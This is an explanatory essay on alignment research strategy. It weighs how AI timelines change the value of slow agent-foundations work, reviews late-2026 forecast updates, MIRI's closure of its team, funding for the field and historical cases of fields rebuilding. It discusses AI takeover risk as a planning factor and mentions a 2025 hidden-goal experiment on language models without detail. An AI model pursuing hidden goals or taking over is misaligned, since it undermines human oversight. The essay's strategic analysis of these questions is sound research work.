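Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy given a particular arrival date. Its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, setting aside how likely each one is.

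The usual argument for prioritising short timelines is that if advanced AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each of them matters more, and the danger of AI taking over is greater. People also argue, on practical grounds, that researchers can aim their work better because they know what today's systems and companies look like, and that skills learned on urgent problems seem to transfer to longer timelines more easily than the other way round.

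Forethought accepts the two main points but thinks the argument leaves out much. If AI takes longer, the field can build up money, people and understanding before the critical period. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate it would be roughly two to six times larger at the end of 2035 than at the end of 2027. But governments and other funders would also have had longer to act, so any one group would have less to add.

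Forethought's more original point is about what preventing a takeover is worth. For work that reduces the risk of takeover,

impact = reduction in risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

and the second factor also depends on the date. Two of the researchers, Mia and Will, estimated it by multiplying four probabilities: that fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values have some power, and that they then avoid serious mistakes in working out and combining their values.

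| Estimated value of the future without a takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both estimates are highest for 2035. They are lower for very short timelines mainly because a few people might seize power during a sudden change, and lower for long ones mainly because authoritarian governments, particularly China's, would have more influence. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, but the order stays the same.

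The two researchers' estimates differ by a factor of three to five for every date, mainly because Mia puts the chance of good enough values at 55 to 65% and Will puts it at 14 to 20%. They write that they could easily have ranked short timelines first on another day. The table is therefore weak evidence about which date is best, and Forethought considers the concept more important than the numbers.

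Forethought's note gives rather little support to slow alignment research. Forethought thinks work against AI takeover has the most leverage if AI is 2 to 10 years away. Within that range, people who can start now have the most leverage at the shorter end and funders at the longer end. It thinks the best opportunities come if AI is 10 or more years away only for work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups.

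Leverage is easy to add to the formula. In the illustration, AI arrives between years 2 and 12 with probability 0.6, and after year 12 with probability 0.3. The near-term project helps in both cases and the slow one only in the later case. If a success in the earlier period counts *L* times as much as a success in the later one, and nothing survives a hand-off, the slow project needs

*V* > (0.6 × *L* + 0.3) / 0.3 = 2*L* + 1

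The threshold is again 3.0 when *L* = 1, and it is 5 when *L* = 2. Forethought's published ratios between 2035 and 2045 are about 1.6 and 1.9. If researchers could reduce the risk equally in both periods, those ratios would raise the threshold to between 4.2 and 4.9.

*L* can also be less than 1. Someone who thinks alignment is almost hopeless unless the field gets more than a decade should mostly plan for worlds where it does. If *L* is 0.2, the threshold falls to 1.4. MIRI's leaders are about as pessimistic as anyone, yet they chose to advocate for a halt rather than pursue slow research.

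### Wentworth's claim that timelines hardly matter

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth argued that most of this calculation is unnecessary. He estimated that building, testing and deploying the field's best current idea would take about 18 months, and probably less than six. If AI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding. For recruiting and training, which take longer to produce results, he put the cut-off at about five years. Whether AI is 10, 30 or 100 years away may greatly affect humanity's chances, but he thought it changes few decisions.

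This is not simply a defence of theory. Wentworth allowed that experiments and engineering might be the best way to understand the problem.

A commenter objected that some ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines, and gave the example of defining agency, which requires long-term work before it produces useful results. They compared this with self-driving cars. A company that needs an impressive demonstration soon will use special road markings and detailed maps, while a company that wants a car that can drive anywhere will work on better general models.

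Wentworth agreed that this was the crux but disagreed about the example. He expects the foundational progress that matters to come from problems that hold back many approaches, so that each solution helps somebody straight away. His own work on abstraction began in agent foundations, and he thought it might be useful for interpretability. If he is right, slow research delivers its value in stages. Suppose a third of the value arrives in each of years 4, 8 and 12, with *S*(4) = 0.75 and *S*(8) = 0.5. The threshold then falls from 3.0 to about 1.7.

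Interpretability has paid out a little like this, through the studies behind the Jacobian lens, but agent foundations mostly hasn't.

In another reply, Jacob Cannell came close to the opposite conclusion. He argued that theorists contribute to a technology early and engineers contribute late. Other people had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers tested their aircraft. If AGI is less than ten years away, most of the theory that will shape it already exists, and a new theorist who needs five years to produce anything will be too late. In the formula, this means that slow research has to be ready well before AI arrives. If it needs a five-year lead, the relevant figure is *S*(17) = 0.2, and the threshold rises to 4.5.

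Cannell's example concerns theory that helps people build a technology. A theory of how to make a finished system safe might still be useful later, particularly if developers could apply it to an existing design. But agent foundations was meant to shape the design itself.

Daniel Paleka objected that short timelines go with dangerous systems that resemble current models, and that research on today's transformers might fail completely on a different architecture. Wentworth accepted that the architecture matters a great deal, but said people should then forecast the architecture rather than the date. Adam Jermyn replied that the two are hard to separate. If humanity lost the ability to make computer chips tomorrow, timelines would lengthen, and researchers would have time to invent quite different kinds of system.

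Paleka's point shows a bias in the formula, which gives a tool finished in year 2 a value of 1 even if AI arrives in year 20. If the tool is useless by then, the near-term project helps only when AI arrives between years 2 and 12, and the threshold falls from 3.0 to 2.0. But some near-term work lasts, because people keep the skills they learned and can build new tools, so the right threshold is probably between 2.0 and 3.0.

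Wentworth's claim was easier to defend in 2022, when he wrote that most forecasters were very confident that AI would not take off within 18 months. Several prominent forecasters no longer believe this, so by his own rule timelines should now affect what they do.

### How far forecasts spread in late 2026

The largest recent change followed a 5 November report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping.

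Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts of two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. All of the forecasters now think the AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give the expert-dominating system a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

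These forecasts have moved quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident. At that point, Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Even his model, the most aggressive of the group's, assigned less than 4% probability to the speed-up they later inferred from METR's report.

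In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Eli Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of the AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance that it arrives in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it has no fallback in case AI takes longer.

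Outsiders can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted the most important data. METR estimates the overall speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. Mother Jones found that even people who worry about extreme risks mostly think those risks are a few years away, not a few months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is progressing more slowly than some forecasts suggest. He found that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. Naam used little or no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't published comparable figures. Real tasks could be much messier than benchmarks, so he and METR could both be right about what they measured, and Anthropic's research could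 still be speeding up.

At the slow end of the range, a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gives a median date of 2050 for AGI. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals at non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a person. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares this with a forecast of AGI in 2027 from the *State of AI Report*, which doesn't define the term. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, so part of the gap may be due to timing.

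Many researchers use a definition of AGI that is easier to meet. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an early October Cybernews poll that asked 103 AI researchers about a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of them, 22.3% said it already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years, yet 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but it shows how much forecasts depend on the definition of AGI.

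Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have been more accurate recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to give less weight to a median of 2050, though 18 months of benchmarks and products can't show when AI will transform the world.

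The table applies the formula to three invented forecasts that roughly cover this range.

| Illustrative forecast | *S*(2) | *S*(12) | Threshold for *V* with no hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Slow | 0.98 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The very fast forecast gives the same threshold as the middle one because a two-year project would probably be too late as well. Someone who believes the very fast forecast should compare slow research with work that produces results in weeks, such as the steering test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That work would almost certainly be ready in time, so the threshold is 1 / 0.1, or 10.

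People who are unsure which forecaster to trust should average the probabilities, not the dates. Giving the very fast forecast an 80% weight and the slow one 20% makes *S*(2) about 0.44 and *S*(12) 0.24. The threshold is then about 1.8 against a two-year project and about 4.2 against one that pays off in weeks. The slow forecast accounts for two thirds of the chance that AI arrives after year 12, despite its 20% weight. An organisation can therefore believe that AI will probably arrive very soon and still find that most of a slow programme's value comes from the chance that it won't.

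## Whether a closed research programme can be rebuilt

Nobody has measured how long it would take to reassemble a closed agent foundations team, and the two-year figure in the calculations above is invented. The real figure depends on how much of the programme's results, people, money and unwritten experience survives the closure. These don't all disappear together, and some are much easier to replace than others.

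### What a closure can destroy

Published results are the part of a research programme most likely to survive its closure. Anyone can still read the proof that logical inductors exist, and "Embedded Agency" (2019) is as good an introduction to its four problems as it was when Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant worked at MIRI.

Know-how is more likely than published results to be lost when a programme closes. Researchers who have spent years on a theory remember which definitions looked good for a month and then failed, and how promising ideas in the area usually go wrong. They rarely publish this, because readers prefer ideas that worked. Sociologists call such knowledge tacit. People pass it on by working together, and often couldn't write all of it down.

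MIRI probably left more unwritten than a university group would have, since it kept most of its results private from 2018. An employee of MIRI, speaking personally in a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". The employee also thought that an ambitious project of 2020 and 2021, involving many people, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. A detailed account of why it failed would help anyone considering a similar project. When MIRI announced the team's departure, one reader asked for a postmortem of its agent foundations work. Demski had the impression that secrecy had also slowed the research, because people outside couldn't respond to it, and in 2024 he began holding some of his research calls in public.

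People trained in the programme may stay in the field, move to a neighbouring one or leave research. A funder can bring them back while they are still interested and reasonably up to date, and much of the know-how returns with them.

An employer that hires newcomers can be harder to replace than any one researcher. It can pay a talented mathematician for two years while they learn the subject, and it gives them colleagues who can answer questions. Someone living on a one-year grant can't offer either. The loss when such an employer closes is easy to miss because it consists of people who never enter the field.

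A closure can also put off funders. MIRI had backed agent foundations for longer than anyone, so when its leaders lost hope, donors who couldn't judge the mathematics had a reason to lose hope too. Following MIRI's lead is partly sensible, but MIRI objected that the work was too slow, which matters less to a donor who expects AI to take much longer.

### After MIRI's team left

MIRI had roughly ten people working full-time on agent foundations before the closure. When it announced their departure, a commenter on its newsletter was already trying to find them fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives and administers money for people without their own organisation. The commenter expected this to work for most of them, but reported that the team hadn't settled on a leader or a shared agenda. Another commenter thought this was fine, and that an organisation hosting individual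 researchers was a better start than trying hard to agree on one plan.

Both had a point, since people who disagree about what to work on may do better separately. But separating meant that no single employer replaced MIRI, and each researcher had to find money alone. Demski lost much of his research time in the first half of 2024 to the decision about the team, and later lost more to grant applications and job hunting. He also asked the public for monthly donations. People inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue roughly the same research, and he did.

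One new organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), had little early funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists two grants to it, along with several to individuals and small groups doing related work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded the whole round.

| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AFFINE, technical research | $165,000 |
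| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | $140,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,667,000** |

Which projects belong in this table is a matter of judgement. CORAL develops the theory around infra-Bayesianism, and Wentworth's work on abstraction only began in agent foundations. On this fairly generous count, the area got just under 5% of the $34.3 million in the round. At an assumed $200,000 a person, that would employ about eight people for a year, nearly the size of the old MIRI team. So there was still enough money for a team in 2025, but it went to people in several places.

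The largest grant was for Sam Eisenstat's programme, and half of the money went through MIRI, where he had been on the team. This slightly resembles an arrangement that MIRI's leaders considered and rejected for the whole team in 2024.

Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares were two of the six evaluators for the round's main track, which recommended $251,000 for Eisenstat's programme and $43,000 for AFFINE's technical research. The fund doesn't publish each evaluator's choices, so nobody can tell from this whether Soares had changed his mind about agent foundations. The fund also designed its process to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator, even if the others are unconvinced, so the process suits an unpopular field.

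The arrangement is still fragile, because one person funded every line in the table. Much of the neighbouring funding in the announcement was conditional. PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, was offered about $1 million, but $994,000 of that depended on it raising the same amount elsewhere by the end of June 2026.

### Training without jobs

The field has rebuilt its conferences faster than its jobs. Iliad, which organises events on the mathematics of alignment, announced a five-day conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. The conference was the third in its series, and Iliad planned for about 35 attendees.

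Iliad also worked with PIBBSS on a residency in London from 5 January to 13 February 2026. It was mainly for mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists with or near a PhD, and paid residents $6,000 to $15,000 for the six weeks. According to PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026*, residents would finish with a research proposal, and Iliad would help them apply to funders for another 6 to 24 months of work.

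The call listed 35 possible projects and starred those that were already more developed and might have an existing team. "Universal Agents", the subject closest to AIXI, had a star, but "Embedded Agency and Decision Theory" and "Tiling, Delegation, Reflection", the topics closest to MIRI's old programme, did not. By the organisers' marking, a newcomer to either of these would have had less existing work to build on and been less likely to find a team to join.

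AFFINE ran a longer course near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026, with accommodation and food covered. *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* invited promising newcomers and aimed to give them a deep understanding of large parts of the problem. The mentors listed included Demski and Cole Wyeth, who had worked with Hutter on AIXI's failures. At least one member of the old team, Demski, was therefore passing on what he knew, alongside teachers who had never worked at MIRI.

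About thirty people took part. The organisers thought there were too few good mentors for each participant to have one, so they built an app where participants marked the topics they could explain to others. Halfway through, they stopped everyone because too many were trying to produce something presentable instead of thinking about the problem. They concluded that the most valuable activity was standing at a whiteboard with other people. That fits the idea that much of the knowledge is tacit, though teachers of any subject might conclude the same.

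When asked whether they would recommend the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10. This shows that they enjoyed it but doesn't show that they will do good research, and the organisers warned against paying much attention to the numbers. The organisers planned another seminar as early as the end of 2026, and a fellowship for people who want to think about the problem for longer. The fellowship would fill more of the gap MIRI left than the seminars do, because a month of teaching is of limited use to someone who then has to take a job in another field.

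### Public money for theory

At about the same time, in July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched a new public source of funding, the Alignment Project, with over £15 million. The total later reached £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60, or about one in 13 of all who applied.

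Many of the projects are theoretical. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how people might control AI systems, using economists' tools for designing rules and incentives. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four Canadian projects that each received $165,000 for one year, with a possible second. In one, Bei Jiang will adapt statistical tools for rare events to estimate failure rates too small for ordinary tests to detect.

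This is good for theory but only partly replaces MIRI. The examples the institute and CIFAR describe mostly concern training, testing or controlling present-day kinds of AI, and none is about what an agent is. Reviewers also judged proposals partly on how "actionable" they were, which puts a theory with no expected use for ten years at a disadvantage.

The money may not last, either. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute wrote that applications for the next round would open that summer. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. A mathematician who has left another subject for alignment can't switch back as quickly as a funder can change its plans.

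### How many people are left

The table adds two other kinds of near-term work to the staff estimates from the 2025 review by Arb Research.

| Area of work | Estimated full-time staff, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting current models through training) | More than 500 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Unlearning | 10–50 |
| Tiling agents | 1–10 |
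| Most other theoretical agendas near agent foundations | 1–10 each |

Several agendas of one to ten people add up to perhaps a few dozen people, allowing for overlap. The review contains some errors. A reader pointed out that three titles in its entry for the company AE Studio didn't match any real papers. But the gap between a handful of people and more than 500 is too large for such mistakes to matter.

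Agent foundations research continued after MIRI's closure. The review lists ten pieces of it from 2025 and four on tiling agents. Theoretical papers can take years to write, so some of this work probably began before the closure. The output of 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of whether the programme can be rebuilt.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI closed a programme the same year MIRI did, but its people had a very different experience. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised the four-year effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. A central part of the plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person.

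Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Fortune (2024) names other researchers who had left by August, among them Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. At the end of 2025, Arb Research found no named successor to the team at OpenAI.

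Much of the research nevertheless continued at Anthropic, where Leike leads a team. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* lists Leike and Kirchner among the people behind the hidden-goal experiment of 2025. Kirchner also worked on Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests of automated researchers. Those tests are close to what the Superalignment team had set out to do, and they happened within the original four years.

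The line of research survived the loss of OpenAI's team and of a public promise of computing power, because another large company wanted the same skills and already had the models and computers. Something similar had happened in 2020, when a group of OpenAI's safety-minded staff left and went on to found Anthropic.

Agent foundations has no such competitor. No AI company has a product that improves when somebody proves a theorem about self-modifying agents, so a researcher who leaves one employer can't easily move to another. The Superalignment case shows that people with skills in demand can take a programme with them, so it is weak evidence that closed slow programmes recover by themselves.

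### What happened to other sciences

Some of the best causal evidence on losing scientists comes from Nazi Germany. From 1933 the government dismissed Jewish and politically unwanted scholars, and during the war Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Fabian Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria that lost different shares of their scientists or buildings. These losses did not depend on whether a department's research was getting better or worse, so he could treat later differences in output as their effects.

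Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings to bombing lowered it by about 0.05. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the loss of scientists still depressed their research decades later, even though universities had refilled the posts. Losing leading scientists did the most damage, because they would have attracted good successors.

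These departments also had to recruit under a dictatorship and then in a divided country, which may have made the effects last longer. A department can also lose more than its subject does. Göttingen lost the mathematicians Emmy Noether and Richard Courant in 1933, but mathematics as a whole lost less, because Courant built up one of the world's leading mathematics institutes in New York.

Short interruptions can also do lasting harm. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Wei Yang Tham, Joseph Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied American laboratories that depended on a single large grant from the National Institutes of Health. They linked university payments to tax and earnings records, then compared staff whose grant lapsed for more than 30 days before renewal with staff whose grant continued. An interruption made staff 3 percentage points (about 40%) more likely to have stopped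 working in the United States. Roughly half of those who stopped seem to have left the country permanently, and they were far less likely to publish afterwards. Those who stayed and worked earned about 20% less than staff whose grant was not interrupted.

This is strong evidence that some people leave rather than wait for money to return, even when the gap is short. The size of the effect in other fields is less clear, because biomedical laboratories employ many students and junior staff on temporary contracts. Some of them may have had to leave because their visas depended on a job. Most people in the study kept working, so a gap of a few months shrinks a field without emptying it.

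The classic study of lost know-how is Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which draws on interviews with weapons designers and compares how long different countries took to build a bomb. Designers relied heavily on judgement learned from older colleagues and from tests. Britain needed more than five years after deciding to build its own bomb, although several of its scientists had worked on the American one. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation of designers retired without training successors, later designers would have to partly reinvent the weapon.

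An American experiment from the 1960s points the other way. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design after about three person-years. Britain's delay had causes besides missing know-how, such as the time it takes to build reactors and make plutonium. The two findings are compatible, because a design on paper is much easier to recreate than the ability to build a bomb, and the physicists already knew that a bomb was possible.

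Neural networks are a more hopeful precedent. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that one-layer networks couldn't do some basic tasks, and many American researchers and funders lost interest. Mikel Olazaran argued in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that the work shrank but never stopped. Teuvo Kohonen continued in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, and in 1980 Fukushima published an ancestor of the networks that later transformed image recognition.

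Neural network research became unpopular again around the end of the 1990s. In 2004 CIFAR, which now helps to fund the Alignment Project, began funding a small programme under Geoffrey Hinton that included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In 2012 a network from Hinton's group won an important image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the rest of the field followed. It had taken only a small group and a patient funder to keep the research going until computers were fast enough.

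Neural networks are well known because they eventually worked, while little is written about small fields that funders supported for years without result. The long gaps between a discovery and its use are also discouraging. Paul Werbos described how to train networks with several layers in his 1974 thesis, but hardly anyone used the written method until David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published it twelve years later, in 1986, after which researchers took it up widely.

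### Which lessons fit a field of a few dozen people

Agent foundations is an extreme case of Waldinger's finding about buildings, because the field has almost no buildings or equipment to lose. Nearly everything it can lose is people and what they know, and German departments took longest to recover from that kind of loss.

A small field also has fewer spare copies of each piece of know-how. Suppose *k* people know why a certain approach failed, and each has a chance *s* of still being active in the field in five years. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them remains is

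1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a lesson has a 50% chance of staying in the field, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them stays is about 99.9% if ten people know it, but only 75% if two do. In a field with thousands of researchers, many people know nearly every such lesson, while in agent foundations some may be known to only one or two. The same rate of departure can therefore be harmless in a large field and serious in a small one. Closing a team also makes departures less independent, since everybody looks for a new job in the same month.

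The finding about leading scientists probably applies here too. People came to MIRI to work with researchers whose papers they had read, and AFFINE was able to attract newcomers in 2026 partly because it offered Demski and others as mentors. If those mentors left, recruiting would be much harder for AFFINE.

The evidence on funding gaps is harder to apply. Someone who can prove theorems about agents can often earn several times as much at an AI company, so a gap could drive them out faster than it drives out biologists. But people who chose agent foundations had already turned down that money, and Demski kept working on the same problems without a salary. Older members of the field may be unusually loyal, though, and someone who has just finished a six-week residency has had much less time to become attached to it.

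Alignment theory would be easier to rebuild than nuclear weapons design in one respect, because theorists don't have to handle explosives or machine plutonium. But a country that lost its weapons designers would still know that bombs work, whereas nobody knows whether a complete theory of aligned agents is possible. New researchers would have to decide from the written record alone which ideas deserved another attempt.

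Supporters of neural networks could also win back sceptics by beating other methods at recognising images. Agent foundations has no comparable test, so if it shrank to a handful of people, its survival would depend for longer on funders who believe in it without such evidence.

### Whether a restart would be cheap

Someone who thinks MIRI's decision did little harm could argue that agent foundations is among the cheapest kinds of research to restart. It needs no laboratories and very little computing power. Its main results are public, and a few people produced the best of them. MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and had developed logical induction by 2016. On this view, a funder who changed their mind could restart the work by hiring ten mathematicians and giving them the papers.

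There are also more potential recruits than there were in 2013. More than 800 teams and individuals applied to the Alignment Project, and most didn't get a grant. Some of those rejected must be capable theorists who would accept funding for slower work, though they would still have to learn the subject.

A restart might even do better than the original. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) examines areas of the life sciences in which 452 eminent researchers died before the end of their careers. The researchers' collaborators published much less in the area afterwards. People who had never worked with them published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This fits one commenter's suspicion that MIRI had become too attached to its own framework. A new group that hadn't absorbed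 MIRI's assumptions might try things that MIRI's researchers had stopped considering.

But newcomers could take over in the life sciences because thousands of trained people were already working in neighbouring fields, with jobs and laboratories of their own. Agent foundations has few such people and almost no such jobs. The Azoulay study is therefore stronger evidence for closing a dominant team when other teams could replace it.

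AI systems would make a restart easier still. They can explain the existing papers to newcomers, search for earlier attempts at a problem and, as the mathematical results of 2026 suggest, prove many statements that would take a person months. They could also recover some of the lost know-how by quickly repeating the same mistakes. If an old approach failed because a definition led to a contradiction, an AI system might find the contradiction in an afternoon, even if nobody had written it down.

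This works less well when a definition was consistent but missed the point, like the rule about shutdown commands. Researchers learn to spot such definitions partly from colleagues who have been fooled before. AI systems learn mostly from written text, so they have little access to this knowledge, which is also what a closure is most likely to destroy. They could imitate the MIRI team's published work without knowing why the team had abandoned ideas it never published.

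A group restarted in 2026 would probably need one to three years to match the quality of the old group's work. Most of the former researchers still seem to be reachable, several people are already teaching newcomers, and AI systems can help with the rest. This estimate is a judgement, and the time needed will grow as people leave. By the early 2030s a funder might have to start from the papers alone, and MIRI's experience after 2013 suggests that this would take at least three years even if it went well. Better AI systems could shorten that, perhaps by a lot.

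The same reasoning suggests that a closed programme's record is easier to preserve than its team. Employing ten theorists costs something like $2 million a year, which a funder might reasonably decline to pay for research that may never be useful. A thorough account of what MIRI's team tried and why it stopped would take a few months of its former members' time. It would help a new human team and give AI systems the part of the record they lack. It is most urgent for the private work from 2018 onwards, since outsiders have nothing else to learn from. MIRI kept that work private because it feared speeding up progress towards superintelligence, so somebody would first have to decide which failures are safe to describe.
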